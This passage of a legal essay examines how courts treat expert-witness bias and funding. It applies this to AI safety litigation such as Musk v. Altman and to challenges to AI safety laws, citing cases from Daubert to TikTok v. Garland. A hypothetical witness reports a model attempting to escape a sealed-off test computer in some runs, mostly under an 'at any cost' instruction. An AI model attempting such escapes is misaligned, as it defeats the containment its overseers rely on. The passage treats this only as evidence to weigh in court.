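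In *Abel*, Rehnquist also wrote that a witness and a party's shared membership in an organization can show bias even without proof that the witness holds its beliefs, though he added that jurors would infer little if Abel and Mills had both belonged to the Book of the Month Club. A lawyer could cite this to justify asking whether an AI expert belongs to the effective altruism movement, particularly if the party calling the expert does too. The comparison with a prison gang is weak because effective altruism has no rule that members must lie for one another. But the movement is closer to the subject of the testimony than a book club is, and a judge would probably allow a few questions and stop a long inquiry into its philosophy.

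Lawyers more often ask about money. vLex's *Section 13.15 Bias and Pecuniary Interest* (2014), part of a guide for Missouri lawyers, calls this one of the most common forms of cross-examination. It quotes a 1930 ruling that jurors are entitled to know who paid an expert, and its examples include an expert who got 44% of their professional income from a single law firm. In federal court, the cross-examiner may normally ask leading questions, which suggest the answer, and may ask about matters outside the earlier testimony if they affect the witness's credibility.

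### The trial in Oakland

The trial of *Musk v. Altman* began on April 27, 2026. On April 30, before the jury came in, the lawyers argued over a slide that Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, had prepared for Russell's testimony, which mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. Molo said that the March order barred only numerical estimates of extinction (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He had some basis, because the judge had tied her finding of prejudice to the unsupported probabilities. But she had excluded the whole opinion, and she now told him that Russell could not talk about catastrophe or extinction.

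Her reason was that the case concerned a charity. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," though she thought a federal court might hold such a trial one day. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she replied, "I believe that you believe that," and said it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology. Musk's interest evidently made her impatient with the argument. A judge hearing a challenge to an AI safety law could not treat the danger as a side issue.

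The jury heard a good deal about Musk's motives. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AGI might be dangerous but argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from it as anyone at OpenAI. Under his questioning, Musk agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI all exist to make a profit. Savitt also brought out that xAI had not released its newest models openly, and that Musk and a group of investors had tried to buy OpenAI's assets. When Savitt asked why he had never started another AI nonprofit, Musk answered, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it."

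Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to far more evidence about the bid. Musk also tried and failed to keep out xAI's safety record, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

OpenAI also missed a chance to present evidence of Musk's bias. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that OpenAI offered the message as proof of "motive and bias". OpenAI probably chose those words because the rules generally keep settlement talks out of evidence but let a judge admit them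 to show a witness's bias. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the message because OpenAI should have offered it while Musk was on the stand.

Russell testified on May 4. He told the jury about job losses, disinformation, discrimination, and malicious people using AI to increase what they can do. He said nobody had yet solved the scientific problem of making AI systems safe. He also said that the first company to build AGI would gain an enormous advantage, and that the race for it could make safety "a secondary consideration".

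SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* put Russell's fee at $5,000 an hour. Wang adds that the total was roughly $250,000, or about 20% of his annual earnings, which implies some 50 hours of work and an annual income of about $1.25 million. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, charged $1,500 an hour but estimated that he had already received between $300,000 and $375,000, according to The Mendocino Voice. Jurors who compared hourly rates would have thought Russell had the larger interest, although Schizer had earned more from the case. The share of an expert's income that comes from the case is probably the best guide, because it suggests how much the expert would miss the work.

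On cross-examination, Local News Matters reported, a lawyer asked Russell whether the financial incentives he had described would also apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI. Russell said he did not know whether it was, but "if that hypothesis is correct, then, yes." With this question, the lawyer used Russell's own opinion against the man who had hired him, without challenging Russell's fee or sincerity. It worked because Russell was credible. If the lawyer had first persuaded the jurors that Russell would say anything for money, they would have had less reason to believe his answer about Musk.

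On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises failed with the others. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, the case offers a ruling on what an AI safety expert may say, but no finding on whether to believe one. That ruling does not bind other judges.

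### Opposing and court-appointed experts

Cross-examination can show that an expert has an interest, but another expert is needed to show that the interest may have affected the work. An opposing expert can rerun a safety test, find a comparison the first expert left out, or point to published results that contradict the report. Rule 26 normally gives a party 30 days after receiving an expert's report to provide a rebuttal report.

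A jury that hears one worried researcher and one skeptic may assume that the field is evenly split, even if surveys show otherwise. Some parties create a different impression by hiring several experts. Musk objected that OpenAI's three experts, Peter Frumkin, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, would repeat one another, but Gonzalez Rogers let them all testify because she had limited each side's total time.

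As an alternative, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets judges appoint their own expert. The expert has to agree to serve, and both sides may depose and cross-examine them. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares that the judge sets. The judge may tell the jury that the court chose this expert, which probably makes the testimony more persuasive.

Judges rarely use the rule. A Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993 found that only about a fifth of the federal trial judges who answered had ever appointed an expert. In the best-known example, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to review the evidence in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. They reported two years later that the evidence did not show the implants caused the diseases at issue. Lawyers for the women objected that one of the four had financial ties to a manufacturer, but Pointer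 kept him.

A judge looking for a neutral expert on catastrophic AI risk would have similar trouble, since many candidates have taken money from technology companies or safety foundations. The judge could ask every candidate to disclose both kinds of funding, or appoint two experts with opposite ties and have them state in writing where they agree. The second approach would be slower, but lawyers would find it harder to dismiss the points of agreement as biased toward one side.

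### Two invented witnesses

Suppose a state requires outside tests of frontier models, and a trade association sues, asking only for an order blocking the law. As is usual in such cases, a judge hears it without a jury. The state calls Joan Pruitt, a safety researcher. In 14 of her 200 test runs (7%), a model working on a sealed-off computer tried to break out. She predicts that later models will succeed within two years. The association's lawyer has read her report and taken her deposition, so he already knows how she will answer his questions.

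| Question to Pruitt | Her answer | What the answer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The state is paying you $600 an hour? | Yes, about $48,000 so far. | She has a modest reason to please the state. The association pays its expert too, so the answer does little to separate them. |
| A foundation that campaigned for this law provides 70% of your institute's budget? | Yes. | Her job depends on people who want the law to survive. The answer does not show that they influenced her tests. |
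| You own shares in a company that the law covers? | Yes, from an old job, worth about $900,000. | She has an interest, but its direction is unclear. The law would cost the company money and might also hold back its competitors. |
| In 100 of the trials, you told the model to finish its task at any cost? | Yes, and 12 of the 14 attempts came from those trials. | Without that instruction, the model tried to break out in 2% of trials. This would be just as true if nobody had paid her. |
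| You used no formula or published method to reach your two-year forecast? | No, it is my professional judgment. | The forecast depends on trust in her, so the foundation's money is a better reason to doubt it than to doubt her measurements. |

The fourth answer weakens her test results the most, and the lawyer can use it without arguing anything about her motives. The fifth could have supported a motion to exclude the forecast before the trial. The state's lawyer may then question Pruitt again and bring out that she published the same forecast in 2019, two years before the foundation's first grant, which would show that the grant did not create her opinion.

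The association calls Neil Haddon, a professor who says that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The state's lawyer cross-examines him.

| Question to Haddon | His answer | What the answer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| You have testified in 11 cases in four years, each time against a regulation? | Yes. | He is a regular witness for one side. Lawyers may choose him because he already agrees with them. |
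| You own 2% of a startup that builds on open models? | Yes. | He gains if the law falls, but only if the law would cost his startup something. |
| You have never tested a frontier model yourself? | Correct. | He relies on other people's research, which is a limit on his knowledge and not a sign of bias. |
| If nobody can estimate the chance, you can't tell the court that it is low? | No, I can't. | His opinion weakens the state's forecast without showing that the models are safe. |

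The question about the startup could backfire. If the state has defended its law by arguing that small companies are exempt, its lawyer can't easily claim that the law threatens Haddon's investment. The last answer also helps the state less than it seems to, because the state bears the burden of proof under intermediate scrutiny.

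## Whether judges discount interested experts

Joan Pruitt, the hypothetical safety researcher who owns shares in a frontier developer, would almost certainly be allowed to testify. Federal appeals courts treat an expert's interest as affecting the weight of the testimony rather than its admissibility, and they have reversed trial judges who excluded a witness because of it. It is harder to tell how much an interest leads jurors to discount testimony, because they don't give reasons. Judges do give reasons when they decide a case without a jury, and a few have bluntly explained why they disbelieved an expert.

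### Why interest goes to weight

In *Cruz-Vázquez v. Mennonite General Hospital, Inc.* (2010), parents in Puerto Rico sued a hospital and its doctors over the premature birth of their daughter, who died two days later. Their only expert, Carlos Ramírez, had taught obstetrics for 26 years but had stopped seeing patients in 2003, when his cancer returned. He had since worked mostly as an expert witness, in about 150 malpractice cases over ten years. In the previous year he had worked only for plaintiffs, and he gave paid lectures with the parents' lawyer. On the fourth day of trial, the judge questioned him without the jury present, decided he was biased, and barred his testimony. The parents could not prove negligence without an expert, so the judge ruled for the defendants.

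The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Puerto Rico, overturned the judgment. Judge Kermit Lipez wrote that the trial judge's reasons "had nothing to do with the scientific validity" of what Ramírez proposed to say. A financial stake in the outcome or a habit of testifying for one side affects how much a jury should believe an expert, but not whether the jury may hear one. Because the jury never heard Ramírez, it could not consider his innocent explanation for his record, that defense lawyers avoid experts who have testified for plaintiffs.

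Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit had considered a more extreme case in *Tagatz v. Marquette University* (1988). Glenn Tagatz, a professor at Marquette's education school, sued the university for giving larger raises to Catholics and to people under 40. He specialized in statistical evidence of job discrimination, so he testified as his own expert, and stood to collect money if the judge believed him. Posner found nothing in Rule 702 to prevent this. He observed that hired experts are "not notably disinterested" either, and thought that whoever decides the facts should be able to take "so obvious a conflict of interest" into account. Marquette had not objected to Tagatz testifying as an expert, so these remarks were not a binding ruling.

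Tagatz lost because his statistics ignored productivity, not because he had a stake in the case. His strongest table covered 28 faculty members and showed that the Catholics had received larger raises, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0048). Marquette answered with a table showing that its most productive scholars happened to be Catholic. Posner explained that a significance test can show that a difference is probably real, but not what caused it.

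Even a suspected contingent fee, which pays an expert only if the client wins, may not justify exclusion. Ethical rules forbid lawyers to offer such fees, but as Posner noted, breaking a rule of professional conduct does not by itself make the evidence inadmissible. In *Taylor v. Cottrell, Inc.* (2015), a trial judge concluded that an injured man's medical expert had such a fee, excluded the expert, and dismissed the claims for neck and back injuries. The Eighth Circuit reversed. Judge Kermit Bye wrote that the trial judge had not identified the expert's interest or explained why it should override the general rule that juries decide questions of bias. The ruling leaves open whether a judge could exclude a witness with a more extreme interest, but the court did not describe one.

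Trial judges routinely apply the rule. Patent Lawyer Blog (2020) describes an Illinois patent case in which the judge refused to exclude an expert accused of bias, citing an earlier ruling that alleged bias is "fodder for cross-examination".

There are practical reasons for the rule. Nearly every expert in a lawsuit is paid, so judges who excluded witnesses for having an interest would have few left, and each side would try to win by disqualifying the other's. Jurors can also ignore a witness without a judge's help. But the rule assumes that they notice the interest and adjust for it sensibly, which is harder when they can't easily tell which way it would bias the witness, as with Pruitt's shares, than when the bias is obvious, as with Tagatz, who might favor himself.

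### Research done for a lawsuit

When judges decide whether to admit expert testimony, they may consider whether the expert did the research for the lawsuit, a fact closely related to interest. The idea comes from the Ninth Circuit's 1995 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, written by Judge Alex Kozinski after the Supreme Court ruled in 1993 and sent the case back. Two families had claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused their children's limb defects.

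Kozinski considered it very significant whether experts were testifying about research they had done independently of the litigation or had developed their opinions in order to testify. He did not object to experts being paid, and remarked that few come to court as "an eleemosynary gesture", meaning as charity. But he noted that scientists usually work in a laboratory or the field, not a lawyer's office. Independent research has usually had to satisfy funders and colleagues. Research finished before an expert was hired also limits how far they can tailor their testimony to the client.

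An expert whose work fails this test can still testify, but the lawyer has to offer other objective evidence that the work is sound, usually peer review and publication. Without those, the expert must explain exactly how they reached the conclusion and point to an outside source, such as a textbook or a published study, showing that other scientists work the same way. None of the families' experts had studied Bendectin and limb defects before being hired for this case or a related one, and none had published their analysis. Kozinski upheld the judgment for the drug company.

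The ruling's reasoning is partly about bias, but it treats an expert's interest as a reason to demand more proof of method, not as grounds for exclusion. The committee that drafted the 2000 amendment to Rule 702 included Kozinski's question in a list of factors for judges to consider, and other appeals courts have used it too. Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, whose practitioners normally work for the courts. The exception is a little awkward because the forensic evaluators in Daniel Murrie's experiment gave offenders higher or lower scores depending on which side they thought had hired them.

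In a case about AI, many of the people whom critics suspect most would pass the test, because it covers interest in a particular lawsuit, not commercial interest or commitment to a cause. A researcher who has lived on grants from safety foundations for ten years and published the same forecast throughout would pass easily. So would an Anthropic engineer who describes tests the company ran before releasing a model, even though the company had billions of dollars at stake. A professor with no stake in AI who designed an experiment because a state attorney general needed evidence would face more questions.

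### The 2023 amendment

Before December 2023, many judges let juries decide whether an expert had enough facts to support an opinion and had applied a method properly. The committee that drafts the evidence rules considered this a mistake. An amendment effective December 1, 2023 made explicit that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement of Rule 702, including that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. Some objections that used to affect only the weight juries gave testimony can therefore keep it out, and a lawyer might hope that an expert's interest is now one of them.

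The Ninth Circuit's first detailed look at the amendment gives that lawyer little help. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), Peter Engilis blamed his blood cancer on Roundup, a weedkiller he had sprayed at his three Florida homes for 25 years. His expert, the cancer doctor Andrew Schneider, listed the possible causes and eliminated them one by one. Schneider's report ruled out obesity because a fact sheet described Engilis as "negative" for it, but the medical records showed a body mass index of 32.9 in 2000 and 33 in 2014, both above the obesity threshold of 30.

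Under questioning, Schneider conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity doesn't cause this cancer, citing his 34 years of practice and an article he had found on Google the night before. His report mentioned neither argument. The trial judge excluded his opinion, and the case ended because Engilis had no other evidence of what caused his illness.

Judge Morgan Christen upheld the ruling. Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had said that judges should apply Rule 702 with a "liberal thrust" in favor of admission, and lawyers often quoted the phrase. Christen wrote that the rule contains no presumption in favor of admitting an expert, and that the result would have been the same under the old text, which the trial judge had applied two weeks before the amendment took effect. Her reasoning concerned only what Schneider knew and put in his report, not his fee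 or who had hired him.

The amendment will still limit what some biased experts can say. An expert who leans toward a conclusion is more likely to state it more strongly than the data allow, and a judge can now exclude the overstatement without discussing why the expert made it. AI researchers' forecasts are vulnerable for this reason. In *Musk v. Altman*, the court excluded Stuart Russell's opinion on catastrophe because it relied on other people's probabilities.

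Christen thought professional experience might be especially informative, and perhaps necessary, for a rare disease that researchers had seldom studied, and less so for a common one. A safety researcher could argue that AI catastrophe resembles the rare disease, since it has no past cases and little settled literature. However, the doctors in the rare-disease case she cited had also consulted the existing studies and were at or near the top of their field. An AI forecaster who wanted the same treatment would need a written report that addresses the published surveys and the published criticism of them, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that such estimates are too unreliable to use.

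### What judges complain about

Judges can treat an expert's interest as a matter of weight and still think it important. Carol Krafka and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges in 1991 and 1998 about problems with expert testimony in civil trials. In both years, the problem judges rated most frequent was experts abandoning objectivity and becoming advocates for the side that hired them.

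Judges also became stricter between the two surveys. In 1991, 75% said they had admitted all the expert testimony offered in their most recent civil trial, compared with 59% in 1998. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision came during that period and probably explains much of the change. When judges excluded testimony, they usually said that the witness was unqualified, or that the testimony was irrelevant or would not help the jury. The surveys are old and record judges' impressions, so they can't show how often experts slant their testimony.

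Judges thus complain most about partisanship but exclude experts on other grounds, perhaps partly because appeals courts allow little else. The trial judge in *Cruz-Vázquez* said he distrusted Ramírez's motives, and the First Circuit reversed him. A judge with the same distrust who found a gap in the expert's data would be much safer on appeal, because trial judges have wide discretion over questions of method and appeals courts overturn them only for abusing it. Some rulings about method may therefore be partly motivated by suspicion about money, which readers of the opinions cannot detect.

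### Trials without a jury

In a trial without a jury, the judge decides the facts and can openly express suspicion of an interested expert. Rule 702 also matters less in these trials, because its main purpose is to keep unreliable testimony from jurors. Judges often admit doubtful expert testimony and decide afterwards how much weight to give it. Three of these trials are well known for what the judges wrote about experts, but they don't show how often judges discount interested experts, since a judge who quietly gives one slightly less credit attracts no attention.

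In *DeBoer v. Snyder* (2014), Judge Bernard Friedman of the federal court in Detroit heard a challenge to Michigan's ban on same-sex marriage. The state called Mark Regnerus, a sociologist at the University of Texas, as an expert witness. In 2012 he had published a survey reporting that the adult children of parents who had had same-sex relationships fared worse on many measures. The Witherspoon Institute, a conservative research group, had provided most of the money, and its correspondence showed that it was confident the study would vindicate the traditional understanding of marriage. Regnerus testified that the funding had not affected his impartiality. Friedman wrote, "The funder clearly wanted a certain result, and Regnerus obliged," and called the testimony "entirely unbelievable".

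Friedman also found that the study failed to compare people raised in different kinds of families, which was its stated purpose. It put respondents in the same-sex group if a parent had ever had a same-sex relationship, even if the couple had not raised them. Many of these respondents had lived through a divorce or separation, which could account for worse outcomes. This flaw would have made the study nearly useless on the question before the court even if a neutral agency had paid for it. Separately, the funder's letters gave Friedman a reason to think the flaw was deliberate and to disbelieve Regnerus personally.

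The Sixth Circuit reversed Friedman later that year, mainly because it thought Michigan didn't have to prove its reasons with evidence. The Supreme Court then reversed the Sixth Circuit in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). How much a judge's opinion of an expert affects the outcome depends on how much the legal test relies on facts.

In *Planned Parenthood Southeast v. Strange* (2014), Judge Myron Thompson of the federal court in Montgomery considered an Alabama law requiring abortion doctors to have admitting privileges at a local hospital. One of the state's experts was James Anderson, an emergency doctor from Virginia. A consultant, Vincent Rue, had helped the state find and prepare its witnesses, and judges in two earlier abortion cases had rejected Rue's own testimony. It emerged at trial that Rue had written a supplemental report that Anderson submitted as his own without checking it.

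Thompson saw three possible explanations. Anderson might have had very poor judgment, he might have lied about how well he knew Rue, or he might have been so opposed to abortion that he would endorse any opinion in favor of more regulation. Any of these badly damaged his credibility. His views on abortion would not have done so alone. Many expert witnesses hold strong opinions, and many get drafting help from lawyers or consultants. Anderson's mistake was vouching for claims he had not examined, and his opinions mattered because they were a possible motive.

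An expert on AI could easily make the same mistake. Advocacy groups and companies write long technical summaries, and a busy professor may be tempted to paste one into a report. If the state's expert in a challenge to an AI safety law had signed a text drafted by the law's sponsors, the challenger's lawyer could ask which of the experiments in it the expert had read. A professor with no answer would probably hurt the state's case more than one who had taken a grant from the sponsors but done their own analysis.

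*Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (2007) is the closest of the three to a dispute over an AI law, because the state relied on a scientist's forecast of a catastrophe. Vermont had adopted California's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, and automakers and dealers sued to block them. Judge William Sessions heard the case without a jury. Vermont called James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and warned that continued emissions could push the ice sheets past a point of no return. The automakers accused Hansen of advocacy and asked Sessions to exclude the testimony.

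Hansen had campaigned publicly for cuts in emissions, but Sessions admitted his testimony and relied on it. Hansen had studied the climate for decades before the automakers sued, had published his work, and could explain the physical reasoning behind his forecast. This case suggests that open commitment to a cause does little harm to an expert's testimony if the method is sound. Hansen's interest was weaker than a frontier developer's, though, because he did not own a company that would gain or lose from the standards.

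The automakers had planned to call Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia who doubted that warming would be severe. He reportedly withdrew after the judge would not keep the names of his funders secret. The automakers still had another skeptical climate scientist, John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Michaels's interest kept his opinion out of the trial without any judge ruling on his honesty or his science. His withdrawal suggests that disclosure can matter more than the rules on admissibility, because a witness with embarrassing funders may prefer not to testify even if the testimony would have been sound.

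Hiding an ordinary interest can also make it a serious problem. In Multnomah County's climate lawsuit against Chevron and other companies, an Oregon judge admonished a lawyer, Roger Worthington, for introducing studies that he may have financed, according to Power 107's *House GOP*. If he had disclosed any payments at the start, the other side could have cross-examined the authors about them.

Sessions also doubted the car industry's forecast that it could not meet the standards at a reasonable cost, partly because the industry had met earlier standards. He did not rely on the carmakers' wish to avoid the expense. A judge can use a forecaster's past predictions to discount a new one without guessing at motives. Few people who forecast AI catastrophe, and few skeptics, have a long record of predictions.

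No judge in these trials rejected a witness's work solely because the witness had an interest. The Supreme Court came much closer in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), about punitive damages for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Several scholars had found in mock-jury experiments that jurors set punitive damages unpredictably, which would have helped Exxon. Justice David Souter wrote in a footnote that because Exxon had paid for part of the research, "we decline to rely on it". He did not identify any flaw in the experiments. The Court reduced the award from $2.5 billion to about $500 million on other grounds, so the refusal did Exxon little harm.

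The justices encountered the mock-jury research as published literature rather than through a witness, so nobody could question the researchers about Exxon's part in the design. A court that cannot test research may reasonably care more about who paid for it. Studies of AI risk often reach judges the same way, cited in briefs by people who did not do the research.

### The climate chapter

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* also reaches judges without cross-examination. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine produce it to explain science to judges. The fourth edition appeared on December 31, 2025, with new chapters on climate science and AI, among others. Jessica Wentz, an environmental lawyer, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, wrote the climate chapter. Both had ties to Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate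 Change Law.

On January 29, 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the center to withdraw the chapter. They objected that it gave firm answers to questions disputed in active lawsuits, and that this left the constitutional right to an impartial court "meaningless", as quoted in Green Building Law Update's *Climate change chapter omitted from federal courts reference manual on scientific evidence* (2026). They also complained that Wentz and Horton appeared not to have consulted anyone who disagreed with them, such as those who wrote a recent Energy Department report that played down the dangers of climate change. Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges* (2026) notes that scientists have criticized that report extensively and that a federal judge ruled in January that the department had broken the law in issuing it.

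The center removed the chapter on February 6. Its director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, informed West Virginia's attorney general in a one-sentence letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). She gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the center found the chapter biased or inaccurate, or wanted to avoid a fight.

Wentz and Horton defended the chapter in Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026), writing that scientists and judges had reviewed it, that it discussed uncertainty in detail, and that the evidence that humans have warmed the climate is overwhelming. Wentz also told ProPublica that none of the major climate lawsuits she knew of disputes the science of warming, because they are about the responsibility of fossil fuel companies. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that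 the authors' affiliation was no different from that of a health law scholar who writes about medical testimony.

The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website for another six months. In July, President Trump ordered officials to look into the academies' federal funding. On August 7 the academies took the chapter down while they reviewed how they had produced it. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reported that the review should conclude by the fall. The academies said it was not about "the validity of climate science". *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual* (Mogensen, 2026) reported that Trump had called the guidance "biased" and "fraudulent".

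The critics' strongest evidence of bias was about who had really written the chapter. In March 2026 Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and critic of the chapter, reported that more than 40% of its passages on extreme weather came from a 2020 law review article, word for word or lightly reworded. Wentz and Horton had written that article with Michael Burger, its lead author, and others, so they were partly reusing their own work, and a footnote in the chapter acknowledged the source. But Burger directs the Sabin Center and also works with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies.

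On September 30, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published emails about the chapter's origins, which Pielke summarized in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* (2026). In December 2022, the academies invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested that he base it on the 2020 article.

Burger disclosed his role in the lawsuits. In March 2023 the center told him that the committee overseeing the manual thought it "inadvisable" for him to be an author, because his involvement might affect how objective the chapter seemed. Wentz and Horton continued, but Burger kept helping to draft and edit the text "behind the scenes", as he put it.

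Burger's conflict affects some parts of the chapter much more than others. The plaintiffs' lawyers would gain nothing from a slanted account of the greenhouse effect, because a physics textbook would expose it. The conflict matters more for attribution, the study of how far climate change or a particular emitter contributed to a given harm, because attribution requires more judgment and could decide how much an oil company owes. The committee had warned Wentz and Horton that judges read the manual for the science and not the law, and that attribution was where "bias toward various legal positions might inadvertently surface". A new author could have rewritten those passages, with Burger's part disclosed. Instead the center withdrew all 90 pages, including physics that no major lawsuit disputes.

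Under the rule in *Cruz-Vázquez*, Burger's work for the plaintiffs would not have disqualified him as an expert witness, if he had the expertise. The committee held him to a higher standard as an author, and with good reason. An opposing lawyer can question a witness about his clients, but has no such chance with someone who writes a reference book. Gertner told Eos that as a judge she read about scientific evidence to supplement, and "sometimes to supplant", what the lawyers told her. An undisclosed leaning in a book that judges use this way could influence many cases without any party having a chance to answer it.

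The law is stricter still with judges. A federal judge must step aside from a case if he or she owns even one share in a company that is a party to it, whereas an expert witness who owns such shares can still testify. In the climate litigation, critics wanted Justice Samuel Alito, who owns oil stocks, to withdraw from a case that the Supreme Court was due to hear in October. A court spokesperson said he didn't have to because he had no stake in the companies named in the case, Clark reported.

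Schachtman, a lawyer who criticized the climate chapter, argues in *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual* (2026) that commitment to a position can distort judgment more than profit does. He cites the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who wrote in 1980 that industry may play down risks but that environmentalists usually exaggerate them. This argument applies to AI safety researchers who own no shares in any company. Applied consistently, it also counts against people who have spent years arguing that regulation ruins industries, and against most experts on any contested subject.

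House Republicans then scheduled a hearing on the subject for November 19, titled *A Climate of Bias* (2026). Fisher's *House GOP* (2026) reported complaints that activists and plaintiffs' lawyers were using seminars and guides to influence judges without full disclosure. The manual's new chapter on AI could attract similar attacks from either side. If it described catastrophic risk as a serious possibility, critics could search the authors' and reviewers' records for grants from safety foundations. If it called the risk speculative, they could search for money from technology companies. The center would find the AI chapter easier to defend than the climate chapter if it published every contributor's funding, including that of people who only helped with the drafting.

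## What the charge can do to a law that rests on the warnings

A judge who hears Joan Pruitt testify at a trial has to decide how far to believe her. When a company sues to block a law, the legislators have already heard the experts and chosen whom to believe, and the judge mainly asks whether that choice was reasonable. A law based on Amodei's forecast could stand even if he is wrong about AI, because a reasonable legislator might have believed him. How much evidence the legislators needed depends on the kind of law. The Supreme Court set out the standard for laws that burden speech in two rulings about cable television.

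### Interested witnesses in the cable television cases

In 1992 Congress ordered cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, requiring larger systems to set aside up to a third of their channels. Broadcasters had asked for the rule. They said cable companies, which competed with them for viewers and advertising, would otherwise drop many stations, and that those stations would decline or close. The cable companies sued, arguing that the rule made them transmit speech they had not chosen. Congress had acted on a forecast about a fast-changing industry, and much of the forecast came from people who stood to gain from the rule.

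In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court decided that intermediate scrutiny applied but sent the case back for more evidence. Over the next 18 months the parties added expert reports, sworn statements and company documents to the evidence Congress had collected, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages. The Court upheld the rule 5–4 in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997).

Justice Kennedy wrote that judges only had to make sure that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence". They didn't have to endorse Congress's economic theory, and they owed its predictions more deference than they would give a federal agency's. Under this standard, courts could uphold laws from two legislatures that read the same studies and reached opposite forecasts.

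In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the dissenters that most of the testimony about cable companies' incentives came from groups now defending the law in court. She named two witnesses from an association of independent stations, the president of the National Association of Broadcasters, and an official of the Consumer Federation of America. In her view, judges who must form their own opinion of the facts should treat testimony from interested people "with a degree of skepticism".

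Kennedy replied that legislatures normally hear from the people a law will affect most. The cable companies had testified too, including Ted Turner, whose company brought the case. The Constitution gives Congress the job of weighing conflicting evidence. He added that much of the broadcasters' testimony cited independent sources and facts that others could verify. The last point matters most for AI because it suggests Kennedy's answer would have been weaker if the broadcasters had offered only their own predictions.

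The broadcasters also had a 1988 survey for the Federal Communications Commission, which found that cable systems had dropped or refused 280 of the 912 stations that responded. Figures from one of the cable companies' own experts showed that by 1992 the typical system left out between 19% and 31% of local stations. Some disinterested evidence favored the cable companies. Federal Trade Commission staff had concluded that the missing stations were mostly distant duplicates or had few viewers. Kennedy could acknowledge such evidence and still uphold the law, because Congress only needed enough evidence to support it, even if the other side had the better argument.

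Four justices rejected O'Connor's criticism about interested witnesses and four endorsed it. Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote, but the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the votes shows that he did not join the part of Kennedy's opinion on anticompetitive behavior, where the exchange about those witnesses appears. A lawyer attacking an AI safety law can therefore say that no majority in the case refused to discount interested witnesses. But a majority did adopt the general standard of reasonable inferences and substantial evidence, and in 2025 the Court cited the cable cases when it deferred to another of Congress's forecasts.

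### A forecast about China

The 2025 case, *TikTok v. Garland*, concerned a danger that had not yet occurred. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, partly because the Chinese government might use it to collect data on about 170 million Americans. The company argued that China had more effective ways to spy and was unlikely to use this one. In an unsigned opinion without dissents, the justices replied that even if China had not yet taken the data, the government could reasonably infer that it might. They repeated a remark from the first cable case that legislators must sometimes make forecasts for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable".

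A state defending an AI safety law would cite this ruling early in its brief, because it shows that judges may accept a prediction about an event that has never happened if the prediction follows from known facts. In TikTok's case, those facts included China's long record of data theft and its laws that can require companies to cooperate with the intelligence services.

The challenger would reply that the justices gave the government extra deference because the law dealt with national security and a foreign adversary. A state legislature has no foreign policy and less capacity than Congress to collect evidence. Kennedy also based deference partly on Congress's authority to make "nationwide regulatory policy". Appeals courts have given similar deference to state and local legislatures, so this argument would probably reduce the deference California receives but not eliminate it.

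TikTok also argued that Congress had a second, improper motive. Some legislators wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating which videos Americans saw, which sounds like regulating the content of speech. The justices did not decide how to treat a law with one acceptable and one doubtful reason. They used the test TikTok proposed, under which the law would survive if Congress would have passed it without the doubtful reason. They concluded that Congress would have, because the House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data collection.

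The same reasoning would limit what a challenger could gain by proving that some legislators supported an AI law to please large developers. The state could answer that the law would have passed anyway because legislators feared a disaster. That answer would be much harder to make if the testimony about the disaster came from those same developers.

### Laws that protect an industry

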